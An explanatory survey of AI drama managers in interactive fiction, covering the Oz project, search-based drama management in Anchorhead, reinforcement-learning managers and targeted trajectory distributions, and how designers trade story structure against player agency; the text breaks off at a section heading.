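# Balancing designer intent against user agency in adaptive AI storytellers

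## What an AI storyteller does and why designers and players pull against each other

An adaptive AI storyteller is a program that runs an interactive story and changes it in response to what the player does. In interactive stories, such as text adventures, role-playing games, virtual-reality dramas and some training exercises, a person acts inside a fictional world and affects what happens next. A designer writes the characters, places and possible events in advance and specifies what a good experience would be. Because the designer cannot be present for every player, a part of the storyteller called the manager (researchers usually write "drama manager" or "experience manager") determines when and how to intervene during play. Research on managers goes back to the 1980s, and much of it concerns how strongly a manager should steer when the player does something the designer did not plan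 for.

*Interactive Narrative* (Riedl and Bulitko, 2013) gives the example of someone playing the prince in *Hamlet*. Shakespeare's Hamlet delays his revenge through most of the play, but this player finds and kills Claudius in the first act. The script doesn't cover what the other characters should do next or whether the story can continue.

A manager that detects the attack on Claudius in time could send Gertrude into the room or make the sword break. It could let Claudius die and give his part in the plot to another character, perhaps Polonius, who takes the crown and has reason to fear the prince. It could also abandon the plot and let the courtiers react as their personalities suggest, or end the play immediately. Breaking the sword preserves four acts of the designer's material but undoes a decision the player has just made. Letting Claudius die respects that decision but leaves scenes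 that no longer make sense, such as the play within the play, which has nobody left to unmask.

### Laurel, the Oz project and the experience manager

Brenda Laurel proposed such a system in a 1986 doctoral dissertation. Crawford's *Fate Makes the Storyworld Go ’Round* lists the thirteen functions Laurel gave to a software agent named the Playwright. They include modeling the plot so far, simulating what the characters might do next, evaluating the results, directing the characters and learning from past sessions. Laurel had first tried to do this with people. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *1994*, a history of one early experiment in the field, Laurel worked in an Atari research laboratory on a room of wraparound screens where a hidden human playwright would direct live actors around a player. Atari disbanded the group by early 1984.

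In the spring of 1990, Joseph Bates and the Oz project, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, ran an experiment in which a participant stood on a stage dressed as a bus station. The participant had no script and was told only to try to buy a ticket. An off-stage director used a graph of possible outcomes to guide the improvising actors, whispering to them through headsets. The group wanted to learn what strategies the director and actors would invent to keep the plot moving, and how the story felt to the participant, before anyone wrote software to do the director's job. Bates compared the director and the user to two players taking turns at chess, except that this director wins when the finished story meets its creator's artistic aims. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Art*, Bates (1993) described the program as the artist's "emissary" during the interaction.

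Riedl and Bulitko trace the drama manager to a 1992 paper by Bates, while Riedl, Thue and Bulitko, in *Game AI as Storytelling*, credit Laurel with proposing it and Bates's group with first investigating it.

The change of name to "experience manager" came with a wider set of uses. Riedl and Bulitko explain that not every interactive narrative needs to be dramatic, and that a science lesson or a training exercise also has a structure that someone wants to preserve. In *A Survey and Qualitative Analysis of Recent Advances in Drama Management*, Roberts and Isbell compare the narrative quality a game designer wants to what a teacher intends a lesson to achieve. The same techniques apply almost unchanged, though their aim may no longer be the player's enjoyment.

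### How the loop runs

Roberts and Isbell find four components in every manager they survey: plot points, manager actions, a model of how players respond, and a model of what the designer wants. A plot point is an event that matters enough for the manager to track. In Michael S. Gentry's horror text adventure *Anchorhead*, which researchers adapted to test managers, opening a certain puzzle box is a plot point, but walking down the street is not.

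The loop starts with an event in the game world. For example, the player shows the puzzle box to the owner of the town's magic shop, who slides a few panels and opens it. The game code recognises this as a plot point and sends a message to the manager, which until then has only watched. Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, describes the same arrangement in the Oz system, where the player could wander and talk for as long as they liked without triggering any computation about the plot.

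Next the manager projects how the story might continue after each action open to it. It uses the player model to estimate what the player will probably do in each case, then ranks the resulting stories by the designer's stated aim, which in many systems is a formula called an evaluation function. Riedl and Bulitko stress that the manager often should not pursue the most likely story, but the best one it can still reach, given that the player remains free to act.

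In the *Anchorhead* example, the manager then sends back an instruction to keep an amulet from the player for now. When the player asks for the amulet, the shopkeeper takes it out of the case, admires it and absent-mindedly puts it back. The player leaves with an open box and no amulet, and the loop starts again at the next plot point.

This version lets the player's move happen first and has the manager reply. Clerc, Sallak and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative*, place the manager earlier. In their model the player only proposes an action *a* in the current state *s* of the world, and the manager applies a function μ that returns what actually happens:

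μ(*s*, *a*) = *t*

Here *t* may be the player's own action or an event that only the manager can trigger, and the world then moves to the state that follows from *t*. The sword that breaks in Claudius's chamber fits this model, since the manager responds to the player's attempted killing by breaking the sword. The model requires an explicit record of the state of the world at each step, which systems such as AI Dungeon, where a language model writes the story directly as text, do not keep. Some newer designs put a language model on top of such a record. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) presents a platform in which language models interpret the player's commands, propose events and drive the characters, while a symbolic layer holds the facts of the world.

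### What a manager can do

Drama managers that follow the Oz design use a few kinds of action, and *Anchorhead* has an example of each. The designer has to write each action by hand and attach it to a particular plot point.

| Manager action | Effect | Example from *Anchorhead* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Makes a plot point happen | A vagrant who knows the family's secrets starts talking about himself, unasked |
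| Hint | Makes a plot point likelier for a while | The vagrant mentions that the key to the crypt is in the basement |
| Block for good | Rules out a plot point for the rest of the game | The bookcase that conceals a safe becomes an ordinary bookcase before the player finds the safe |
| Block for a time | Suspends a plot point | The shopkeeper holds on to the amulet |
| Unblock | Restores a suspended plot point | A safe that the manager had removed turns up in a place the player has not yet visited |
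| End the story | Closes the game at a suitable moment | The game ends once the player has looked through a telescope and seen an evil god approaching Earth |

A hint changes the odds of what happens next but leaves the choice with the player. Roberts and Isbell describe the usual way to calculate those odds. Every plot point has a coefficient, and its probability is that coefficient divided by the sum of the coefficients of all the plot points that could happen next. If three are possible and each has a coefficient of 1, each has a 1/3 chance. A hint that multiplies one coefficient by 3 raises that plot point's chance to 3/5 and lowers the others to 1/5 each. This is a modelling assumption, and a real player may ignore the hint.

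Causing or blocking events works more reliably than hinting, but the player is more likely to notice it. Roberts and Isbell describe a designer who wants the player to enter a certain building. Herding the player through the door would work but would be obvious, while a strange noise from inside might draw the player in without making them feel pushed. A manager can remove a safe the player has never seen, but removing it after the player has examined it breaks the fiction. A permanent block also can't be undone, so if the player does something the player model rated unlikely, the story may need the blocked event.

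### The narrative paradox

Researchers call this difficulty the narrative paradox. *Emergent Narrative, Social Immersion and "Storification"* describes it as the problem of reconciling a user's participation in events with the satisfying structure those events need to count as a story. Aylett ran into it while moving the Teletubbies, characters from a television programme for very small children, into a three-dimensional virtual world. On television the programme makers script everything and place the camera, but in the virtual world the user can move about at will and may be looking the other way when something interesting happens. Mateas put it more bluntly: "Story is predestination; interaction is freedom."

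Clerc and colleagues complain that what counts as satisfying is often left vague. Their working definition requires only that the player never gets stuck, reaches one of the intended endings, and passes through the key moments the designer marked. Even this is hard to guarantee, because the player does not know the script. Riedl and Bulitko distinguish three kinds of players who break the plot: those who do so because they do not know where it was going, those who want to take it somewhere else, and mischievous players who are testing how the system will respond.

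Designers do not write a continuation for every choice because, as Riedl and colleagues explain, the material to write at least doubles at each branching point, and any one player sees only one branch. Ten successive two-way choices lead to 1,024 different endings. Commercial games therefore tend to give players plenty of freedom in small things, such as where to walk and whom to fight, but very little over the plot. A manager is meant to give players more freedom over the plot without the designer writing every branch, so it has to use material written for other situations to respond to whatever the player does.

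### Three accounts of agency

How deeply designers and players conflict depends on the definition of agency, which players are supposed to be losing. Researchers have defined it in at least three ways.

Janet Murray's 1997 book *Hamlet on the Holodeck* gave the definition of agency that most later authors quote. *Agency Reconsidered* (Wardrip-Fruin, Mateas and colleagues, 2009) sets it out alongside the definitions that followed. Murray defines agency as an experience, "the satisfying power to take meaningful action" and to see the results of one's choices. In a board game of pure chance, players spin dials, move pieces and hand over money, but they have no agency because they neither choose these moves nor intend their effects. Chess gives players far more agency, even though it involves less activity, because they choose their moves.

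In *A Neo-Aristotelian Theory of Interactive Drama*, Mateas sets out to define agency in a way that tells designers what to build. A game gives the player material for action (objects, other characters and things to say), and its plot gives the player reasons to act by making some actions dramatically probable. Mateas argues that players experience agency when the two match. The adventure game *Zork Grand Inquisitor* fails because it has many objects to pick up and combine but gives players little sense of why any of them would help defeat the Grand Inquisitor, and adding more objects would not fix this. The shooting game *Quake* has almost no plot, but the plot it has (everything that moves will try to kill you) calls for exactly the actions the game provides. Mateas concludes that adding a richer story to a shooting game would reduce agency if the player could still only shoot, because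 the story would suggest other actions, such as questioning a character or taking a sample to the laboratory.

On this account, plot and agency need not conflict, because without a plot the player has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Wardrip-Fruin, Mateas and colleagues later redefined agency again. They argue that it occurs when the actions players want to take are among those they can take, and when a working computational model of the fictional world supports those actions. They deny that agency means free will or being able to do anything. A well-made game makes players want things that it can let them do. Unlike Murray's account, theirs requires a model. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist, invites the user to type anything, and for a few exchanges the user may feel understood. But the program only rearranges the user's own words, and sooner or later a garbled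 reply reveals this. *SimCity* also disappoints its players' first expectations about how a city works, but it does simulate a city, and players get better at acting on it as they learn how it behaves.

The same authors consider a player who holds a controller and watches a recording without knowing it, while every move on screen happens to be the one the player wanted at that moment. If agency is purely an experience, this player has it. Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues call this the illusion of agency and reserve "agency" for cases where the software responds. The gap between felt agency (the influence players report) and the influence the system gave them matters a lot for managers, which Riedl and Bulitko say should work without the player noticing.

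The accounts also lead to different judgments of the death of Claudius. Murray's depends on whether the player meant to change the kingdom and sees it change. Mateas's depends on whether the motives the plot provides match the actions available to the player. Once the ghost has demanded revenge, the player has an excellent reason to kill the king, but can't act on it if the sword cannot hurt him. The designer could let the sword work, or could weaken the motive by leaving the king's guilt in doubt. For Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues, the software would also need some model of a court whose king has died, because a few lines of scripted mourning would leave the killing without consequences that the player could build on.

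Language models have made this last requirement more pressing. A storyteller that uses one to write the narration or play the characters will accept almost any action the player types. *Elsewise* (2026), a paper on a tool for designing such stories, draws on the older theory to argue that letting players take an action does not give them meaningful agency if nothing in the story supports it. It adds that designers who work with language models cannot fully determine which actions have that support, whereas designers of conventional interactive stories usually could.

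### Five views of how far to steer

Researchers have built AI storytellers on five broad views of the right trade-off between designer intent and player agency. In the first, the designer writes a formula that scores complete stories, and the storyteller searches for the actions most likely to lead the player to a high score. In the second, the designer specifies how often different stories should occur, so the storyteller aims for a varied set across many sessions. In the third, a planning-based storyteller starts from a plot that the designer prefers and repairs or protects it whenever the player does something that would break it. In the fourth, the storyteller fits the story to the individual by learning from data what a given player is likely to do or enjoy. In the fifth, the player leads, and the story emerges from what the player and the characters do, or from what a language model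 writes in reply.

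## Maximising a designer's score: search-based storytellers

Joseph Bates had compared the manager to a chess player, and Peter Weyhrauch, another member of the Oz project, turned that idea into a working method. He built a manager that searches ahead for its next action and tested it in his 1997 doctoral dissertation. The designer supplies an evaluation function, and the manager takes the action that leads, on average, to the highest score. Researchers call this method search-based drama management.

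### Why let a program make the trade-offs

Most games steer their stories with local rules, such as making a character hide behind the counter if the player is in the room and has a gun. In *Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management*, Nelson, Roberts and colleagues (2006) point out that the designer needs a rule for every combination of conditions a player might bring about, and that rules tied to single moments rarely produce a story with an overall structure. They assume that designers find it far easier to describe a good session than to write all those rules.

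A designer's goals often conflict, and which ones conflict depends on what the player has just done. Suppose a designer wants players to explore widely at first, to have a reason for each discovery and not to feel pushed. A player of *Anchorhead* opens the puzzle box early and finds a lens inside, with no idea what it is for. A hint about the observatory, where a telescope is missing its lens, would explain the discovery. It would also be a small push, and it would send the player down one line of the plot before they had seen much of the town. A designer could settle this case by hand, but a large story has far too many like it, so the manager settles each one by calculating which option scores best.

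Chen, Nelson and Mateas (2009), in *Evaluating the Authorial Leverage of Drama Management*, checked whether the method saves work. They used a learning algorithm to translate the manager's behaviour into equivalent ordinary triggers. Then they measured how complicated those triggers were, how much the manager's behaviour changed when the story changed, and how much the stories branched compared with trigger-driven stories of equal quality. They concluded that the method lets designers get more out of their effort.

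In *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management*, Nelson and Mateas argue that a manager maximising a score need not drag every player through the same top-rated plot, because the formula rates the whole interactive experience, and a plot that would please a reader can make a poor session. Weyhrauch's formula, for instance, gave higher scores to sessions in which successive plot points happened near each other. A novel can change location in every chapter without harm, but in a game this probably means that the player is trudging around the map between events. If the formula rates the experience, the designer can also make it rate how much choice the player had. Structure and agency then count towards a single score, and the manager trades one against the other at a rate the designer has set.

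Nelson and Mateas connect this to Mateas's account of agency as a match between the available actions and the reasons the plot gives for them. Hints and caused events add reasons, but a caused event also takes the decision away from the player for that moment. A block removes something the player could have done. Bryan Loyall, another Oz researcher, described the manager as stepping in when the player would otherwise be lost and letting the player drive the story the rest of the time.

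Mateas describes how a designer builds such a formula. The designer writes an ordinary, non-interactive story as a sequence of important moments (a ninety-minute film has perhaps twelve to fifteen), works out why that sequence is good, and turns the reasons into features that a program can measure. The designer then rates a batch of sequences by hand, including the original story, and checks that the formula's scores roughly match those ratings.

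The game makers Tale of Tales find this recipe highly problematic. They think a story loses its essence when it is taken apart and put back together, and they point out that the user doesn't appear in any of the steps: "It's all about the author and what she wants". This criticism of the recipe seems fair, since a designer who starts from a linear story is likely to extract the virtues of linear stories. Weyhrauch and his successors answered part of it by adding features for the player's freedom, but the designer still decides how much that freedom counts, without consulting the player.

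### The features of a good session

The evaluation function is a weighted sum:

E(*h*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*h*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*h*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*h*)

Here *h* is the complete history of a session, meaning the plot points in the order they happened and everything the manager did. Each feature *f* measures one property of that history on a scale from 0 to 1, and each weight *w* reflects how much the designer cares about that property. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the score also lies between 0 and 1.

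Nelson and Mateas (2005), in *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead*, used seven features. They rearranged the second day of the story so that it could stand alone and had two subplots, each with its own ending. In one subplot, the player finds the puzzle box in a safe and uses the lens inside it to see the evil god through the telescope. In the other, the player gets the vagrant to talk by giving him a flask of liquor, and hears about William, a deformed child who supposedly died soon after birth. William's coffin contains an animal skeleton, and when the player shows the vagrant the skull, he admits that William is alive. The vagrant, now afraid for his life, gives the player a key to the sewers in return for the amulet from the magic shop. A book in the sewers sets out the whole family history.

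Three of the features describe qualities that Nelson and Mateas would want in any story of this kind:

- **Location flow** goes up with the number of pairs of plot points that happen in the same place, because they judged constant wandering to be undesirable.
- **Thought flow** does the same for topics. The designer labels both finding the safe and learning its combination with the thought "safe", and a session scores higher if the player does one straight after the other.
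- **Motivation** rewards plot points that follow from something the player already knows. If the player has seen the telescope with its missing lens, opening the puzzle box is a motivated discovery. Without the telescope, the lens comes out of nowhere. The designer decides which plot points motivate which.

Two more features deal with the subplots. **Plot mixing** measures how much the early part of a session draws on both subplots, since a player who finds one and follows it straight to an ending misses most of the town. **Plot homing** measures how closely the later part sticks to a single subplot, so that the player doesn't keep switching between the two and reach an ending by accident.

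The remaining two rate the manager's own behaviour. **Choices** counts how many plot points could have come next at each moment of the session, given the rules of the world and whatever the manager had caused or blocked. If the manager caused an event directly, only one thing could have followed, so the player had no influence at that moment. Nelson and Mateas explain that without this feature, a manager with plenty of blocks would reduce the game to a single line by leaving only the best story by the other measures possible. **Manipulativity** penalises interventions that players are likely to notice. The designer rates each manager action, so that a quiet hint is penalised less than an event that happens without warning.

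Weyhrauch had measured freedom differently. His *options* feature lists twelve goals that a player of his test story might have. One is to talk to a character named George about a new will. This goal becomes active when the player finds a note that mentions the will, and it lapses once the player has had the conversation or events have made it impossible. The score is highest when many goals are active early in the game and fewer are active towards the end.

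A program can compute the choices feature without extra work from the designer, but the feature counts all alternatives equally, so a moment with five trivial errands scores higher than one with two decisions that settle the ending. Weyhrauch's feature requires the designer to think through what players might be trying to do, which brings it much closer to Murray's idea of agency as meaningful action. Both are calculated from the session's record, so neither measures whether players felt they had influenced the story.

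The formula also depends on how finely the designer divides the story into plot points, because all plot points count equally. If the designer treats one conversation as a single plot point and another as ten, the second weighs ten times as much in the score, and the player model also treats it as ten times as likely to come up. Too many unimportant plot points reduce the influence of the important ones. Nelson and Mateas advise including only plot points that the manager might want to change or that significantly affect quality, and admit that this is a subjective judgment.

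### What a weight on choice does

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a story has reached a point where only two events can come next. Event A leads to a story with a structure score of 0.9, and event B leads to one with a score of 0.5. If the manager does nothing, the player is equally likely to reach either event, so the expected structure score is 0.7. Both events are possible, so the choices score is 1.

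The manager could instead force A, which raises structure to 0.9 but lowers choices to 0. Or it could hint at A. If the hint makes A three times as likely as B, the player reaches A with probability 0.75, so the expected structure score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. Choices stays at 1 because the player could still have gone to B.

Let the designer put a weight of *w* on choices and 1 − *w* on structure:

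| Manager action | Total score | *w* = 0.05 | *w* = 0.15 | *w* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.7 + 0.3*w* | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.85 |
| Force A | 0.9 − 0.9*w* | 0.855 | 0.765 | 0.45 |
| Hint at A | 0.8 + 0.2*w* | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Forcing the event scores higher than doing nothing only when 0.9 − 0.9*w* is greater than 0.7 + 0.3*w*, so *w* must be below 1/6. Hinting scores higher than doing nothing at any *w* below 1, and higher than forcing once *w* passes 1/11. The manager therefore forces the event when the designer gives choice a weight below 1/11, and hints when the weight is higher.

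The tools available matter as much as the weight. At *w* = 0.15, the manager hints if the designer has written a hint for A, and forces the event if not. The result also depends on the player model. If real players ignore the hint, they reach A only half the time, and the manager scores 0.745 instead of the expected 0.83, which is less than the 0.765 it would have scored by forcing the event.

Designers can therefore turn a coercive manager into a restrained one by changing a single number. Nelson and Mateas reported in 2008 that raising the weight of choices from 15% to 50% cut interventions from about fifteen per session to about five. The right weight is hard to choose because the method offers no way to decide whether a little more structure is worth a little less freedom. A designer who sets the weight at 0.05 may not realise that this in effect tells the manager to force events.

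### Looking ahead

Comparing the three actions above is a search one step deep. A real session has many steps, and an action that looks good now can spoil a better plan later, so in principle the manager should search to the end of the session.

A chess program does this by assuming that its opponent will always make the most damaging reply. Players of a story are not trying to ruin it, so Weyhrauch replaced the worst case with an average. At the manager's turn the search takes the action with the highest value, and at the player's turn it averages over the plot points that could come next, each weighted by its probability under the player model. Computer scientists call this expectimax search. If V(*h*) is the value of a partly complete history *h*, then

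V(*h*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*p* | *h*, *a*) · V(*h* followed by *a* and *p*)

where *a* runs over the actions open to the manager, including doing nothing, and *p* over the plot points that could follow. Once the story is over, V(*h*) is simply the evaluation function's score. Weyhrauch's player model, which later researchers kept, stands for someone who explores more or less at random, so every available plot point starts with the same coefficient and only a hint raises it.

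This calculation can't be completed for a story of any real size. Twenty-nine plot points could occur in 29!, or about 9 × 10³⁰, different sequences if their order were completely free. Ordering rules greatly reduce the number (the player can't open the safe before finding it and learning the combination), but every choice the manager has multiplies it again. Weyhrauch got around this for his small test story by using symmetries to collapse the whole search into a table of about 2.7 million entries. Nelson and Mateas estimated that the same table for their part of *Anchorhead* would need at least hundreds of millions of entries and take up gigabytes. It would also be awkward to maintain, because a programmer has to rework how the table is built whenever the designer changes the features.

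Weyhrauch's practical alternative was a sampling search called SAS+. It examines every combination of manager action and plot point down to a fixed depth, perhaps only one plot point ahead. From each position at that depth, it generates a fixed number of complete stories in which the simulated player continues at random and the manager takes no further action. It values each position by the average score of those stories. Before sampling, SAS+ makes every temporarily blocked plot point available again, because otherwise some of the sampled stories could never reach an ending.

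### *Tea for Three* and *Anchorhead*

Weyhrauch tested the method in 1997 on *Tea for Three*, a simplified version of Infocom's text adventure *Deadline*. The raw scores are arbitrary numbers, so researchers in this area report percentiles. They generate many sessions without a manager, score them, and see where the managed sessions would rank among them. SAS+, a crude, fast search that looks only one plot point ahead, produced sessions whose average score was at the 97th percentile of the unmanaged ones. The full search, which finds the best possible result, reached the 99th. Because the fast search did almost as well, the approach looked ready for real games. In 2004 Loyall reported some success with it in *The Penguin Who Wouldn't Swim*, a commercial prototype from Zoesis Studios.

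Weyhrauch's test and all the *Anchorhead* experiments that followed in 2005 and 2006 used simulated players. A program played each session by drawing plot points at random from the player model, without the game's text, rooms or puzzles. The experiments therefore measure how well a manager can raise the designer's score when players behave as the model predicts, but not whether that score matches what people enjoy. Researchers tested with people only later.

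*Anchorhead* was a much larger story. The full game has well over a hundred significant plot points, and Nelson and Mateas used 29 for their version of the second day. They gave the manager 30 actions: four permanent blocks, five temporary blocks with five matching unblocks, four ways of causing an event, ten hints and two endings. Weyhrauch's fictional house was small enough for the manager to use any action at any time, but in a town the manager can't have the vagrant bring up a subject when the player is across town. Nelson and Mateas therefore let the designer restrict an action to the moments just after a particular plot point, or after any plot point in a particular place.

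They compared 10,000 unmanaged sessions with 100 managed ones, giving SAS+ two seconds for each decision. The average managed session scored at the 64th percentile. The median was the 59th percentile when the simulated player ignored hints and the 63rd when the player followed them as often as the manager expected. This was better than no manager, but far below the 97th percentile.

To test whether the manager had lacked the right actions, Nelson and Mateas gave it ways to cause, temporarily block and unblock every plot point, a set of actions that nobody could plausibly write into the real game. This near-total control over the story should have raised the scores, but they fell below those of sessions with no manager. A proper search could never do worse than no manager, because it could always match that result by choosing to do nothing every time. Nelson and Mateas concluded that SAS+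 itself had failed.

The trouble comes from actions that only help in pairs. Suppose the designer wants the player to notice the missing lens in the telescope before finding the puzzle box. A good plan is to block the safe now, wait until the player has been to the observatory, then unblock it by hiding it somewhere the player has not yet visited. The benefit depends on the second action, which may come many plot points after the first. A search one step deep judges the block by sampling stories in which the manager never acts again and the safe becomes available after the next plot point. In those samples the player may well find the safe too early, so the block appears to achieve almost nothing. Researchers in the group compared this search to a chess program that looks three moves ahead and so cannot plan a combination of five.

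SAS+ can also err in the opposite direction. Its samples treat a block as ending on its own, but in play the block stays until the manager uses an action to remove it. This probably explains part of the damage in the test with unlimited control, where the manager could block any plot point.

Results from running the two subplots separately support this. The manager improved sessions that lead to the book in the sewer much more than those that lead to the evil god. Most actions in the evil-god subplot are temporary blocks and their unblocks.

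### Learning the manager's choices in advance

A manager that has to decide within seconds during play cannot search deeply, but it can train for days before the game ships. In 2006 Nelson, Mateas, David Roberts and Charles Isbell trained a manager in advance using temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning that Gerald Tesauro had used to teach a program backgammon.

The method learns an estimate of V for every partly complete story. It begins with arbitrary estimates and plays through thousands of simulated sessions. After each plot point it moves the estimate for the previous state *s* a little way towards the estimate for the new state *s′*. In its simplest form the rule is

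V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + η[V(*s′*) − V(*s*)]

where η is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. At the end of a session the evaluation function supplies a true score in place of an estimate. Over many sessions these true scores work their way backwards through the states that led to them, until even an early state carries a fair estimate of how its sessions turn out. During play the manager then picks the action that leads to the state with the highest value, which takes almost no time.

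There are too many states to list, so the group trained a neural network to estimate the values. Because order matters in a story, they recorded it in a grid with a row and a column for each plot point, marking a cell when the row's plot point happened after the column's. If plot points 3, 4 and 2 have occurred in that order, the marks go in row 4 under column 3, and in row 2 under columns 3 and 4.

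Training against the usual simulated player, who explores at random, gave mediocre managers. In backgammon the program has an opponent who exploits its mistakes, and some researchers think this is why Tesauro's method worked so well there. The group therefore built a simulated player who could work against the manager. Nelson and colleagues give the probability that this player moves to state *sᵢ* as proportional to

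exp(α · β(*sᵢ*) · V(*sᵢ*))

V is the manager's current estimate of how good each state is. When α is negative, the player is adversarial and prefers states that the manager rates badly, and when α is positive, the player cooperates. The factor β is larger than 1 for states that the manager has tried to make more likely, for instance by a hint, and 1 for all others. If two possible next states have values of 0.9 and 0.5 and there are no hints, the player chooses the worse one about 88% of the time when α is −5, and the better one equally often when α is +5. In most of the successful training runs, the player made an adversarial move with some fixed probability and a cooperative one otherwise.

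On the subplot that ends with the book in the sewer, sessions run by the manager trained in this way had a mean percentile of 72.21 and a median of 73.80, compared with 66.40 and 57.62 for search. The learned manager was more consistent, mainly because it avoided the cluster of poor sessions that search kept producing, although search reached the top scores more often. The group ran 2,000 simulated sessions for the learned manager and 100 for search.

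Nelson and colleagues also compared the methods on both stories. The *Anchorhead* version here contained the plot points of one major subplot.

| Method | *Tea for Three*, mean | *Tea for Three*, median | *Anchorhead* subplot, mean | *Anchorhead* subplot, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAS+ search | 96.3 | 96.7 | 42.5 | 50.5 |
| Learning against a random player | 81.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 70.5 |
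| Learning against a mixed player | 91.3 | 93.3 | 82.8 | 83.6 |

The figures are percentiles of the unmanaged sessions. Search repeated Weyhrauch's success on *Tea for Three* almost exactly, so his result was sound for his story. On *Anchorhead*, the average session managed by search scored worse than the median unmanaged session. That average is more than twenty points below search's mean in the other comparison, so the exact size of the gap between search and learning deserves little weight. Learning still did better than search on *Anchorhead* in both comparisons.

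The two stories' score distributions help explain why. In unmanaged sessions of *Tea for Three*, scores spread smoothly around a single peak, so decisions that each look good at the time usually add up to a good session. The *Anchorhead* subplot has three separate peaks, which suggests that a few turning points decide whether a session will be poor, middling or good. Sessions under search still fell into all three groups. Ordinary learning almost eliminated the worst group, and learning against the mixed player left a single peak near the top. When the researchers ran different managers side by side, search first disagreed with the learned managers after 1.4 plot points on average. The learned managers agreed with one another for about five, and most of their disagreements came after the same few plot points.

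It is surprising that training against an opponent helps a manager that will face players who merely explore, because machine learning systems are normally trained on the kind of data they will meet in use. Nelson and colleagues suggest that an adversary teaches the manager to keep the story away from states where a player could easily do harm, and that this caution helps with other players too. Adding cooperation keeps the manager from being too cautious, because some dangerous states also lead to remarkably good sessions. Their results fit this account but do not prove it. Of the opponents they tried, a fully cooperative one consistently gave the worst training, and a fully adversarial one also did poorly on the larger version of *Anchorhead*.

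On that larger version, with both subplots, neither search nor learning achieved much with the 30 actions the designers had written. The group then repeated the test of near-total control, this time adding hints. Search did badly again, but the learned manager scored consistently very well. This suggests that the earlier weakness came from a shortage of useful actions and that designers would have to write more of them.

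When the researchers read the high-scoring stories, they found that nearly all were the same. The manager had identified a very small range of excellent stories and forced one of them to happen every time, whatever the simulated player did. The formula included the choices feature, but at its weight the manager scored higher by forcing events than by leaving the player free. Nelson and colleagues suggested that the formula might have to reward variety across sessions, because scoring each session separately does not measure how similar they are.

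## Aiming for a varied set of stories instead of one best story

After the *Anchorhead* manager forced the same few stories on every simulated player, some of its builders questioned the goal they had given it. In *Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs* (2006), Roberts, Nelson and colleagues objected that this outcome counts as a success when the manager's goal is to maximise story ratings. If it can bring every player to one top-rated story, it has nothing left to improve. Any remaining variety comes from players behaving unpredictably, and a manager with strong enough actions can cancel that out. Designers also want people to play more than once. The group therefore proposed that the designer specify how often each story should happen, and that the manager try to match those frequencies over many sessions.

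They called this problem a targeted trajectory distribution Markov decision process, or TTD-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes decisions under uncertainty using a set of possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each new state, and a reward. Solving it gives the best action in every state. A TTD-MDP replaces the reward with a target probability for each complete trajectory, which is the sequence of events in a story. Solving it gives a probability for each action, so the manager may act differently in two identical situations.

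### Matching a target

Suppose a very short story can end in two ways, A and B, and the designer wants A in 60% of plays. Players reach A half the time without help. The manager has one action, which forces A. If it does this in a random fraction *r* of plays, A happens in all of those and in half of the rest:

*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) = 0.6

This gives *r* = 0.2, so the manager forces A in a random 20% of plays and doesn't intervene in the rest. Half of the players it forces would have reached A anyway, so it changes the ending for 10% of players. A maximiser that scored A above B and put no weight on player choice would force A on everyone.

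If the manager could only hint, and a hint raised the chance of A to 75%, it would hint in 40% of plays instead. Some targets cannot be reached. With the same hint and a target of 90%, the calculated solution is to hint in 160% of plays and do nothing in −60%. In such cases, Roberts and colleagues set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Here the manager would hint every time, and A would happen in 75% of plays.

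A longer story needs a tree. The root is the start of the story, each branch adds a plot point, and each leaf is a complete story with its target probability. The algorithm adds these probabilities up towards the root, so every node holds the total for all the complete stories that can still follow from it. The totals on a node's branches show how often the story should go each way from there. The algorithm then looks for action probabilities that satisfy one equation for each branch:

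P(*t′* | *t*) = Σ P(*t′* | *a*, *t*) · π(*a* | *t*)

Here *t* is the story so far, *t′* is the same story one plot point later, and the sum runs over the manager's actions *a*. P(*t′* | *a*, *t*) comes from the player model, and π(*a* | *t*) is the probability that the manager takes action *a* given *t*.

Setting negative values to zero does not always give the best available answer, and the first algorithm offered no guarantee about the error over whole stories. Bhat, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in *A Globally Optimal Algorithm for TTD-MDPs*, fixed both problems by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another:

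D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*h*) log [*p*(*h*) / *q*(*h*)]

The sum is over complete stories *h*, where *p* is the designer's target and *q* gives the frequencies the manager achieves. The divergence is zero when *p* and *q* match, and it grows without limit as the frequency of a story the designer wanted approaches zero.

The probability of a complete story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The whole problem therefore splits into a separate one at each node, where the manager chooses π to maximise

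Σ *m*(*t′*) log [Σ P(*t′* | *a*, *t*) · π(*a* | *t*)]

The outer sum is over the possible next steps, the inner sum is over the manager's actions, and *m*(*t′*) is the total target probability at *t′*. In the two-ending story, the manager maximises 0.6 log(0.5 + 0.5*r*) + 0.4 log(0.5 − 0.5*r*), which again gives *r* = 0.2. The choice at one node doesn't limit the choice at another, so solving each node separately gives the best result for the whole tree.

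The nodes can also be solved in any order, so the manager can solve each one only when the player reaches it. Each takes under a millisecond if the totals *m* are available, but for a large story the manager may have to estimate the totals by sampling. In practice, the old and new algorithms gave almost identical results on *Anchorhead* and on a small grid puzzle. Bhat and colleagues had to construct special cases to show a clear gap.

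### Writing the target

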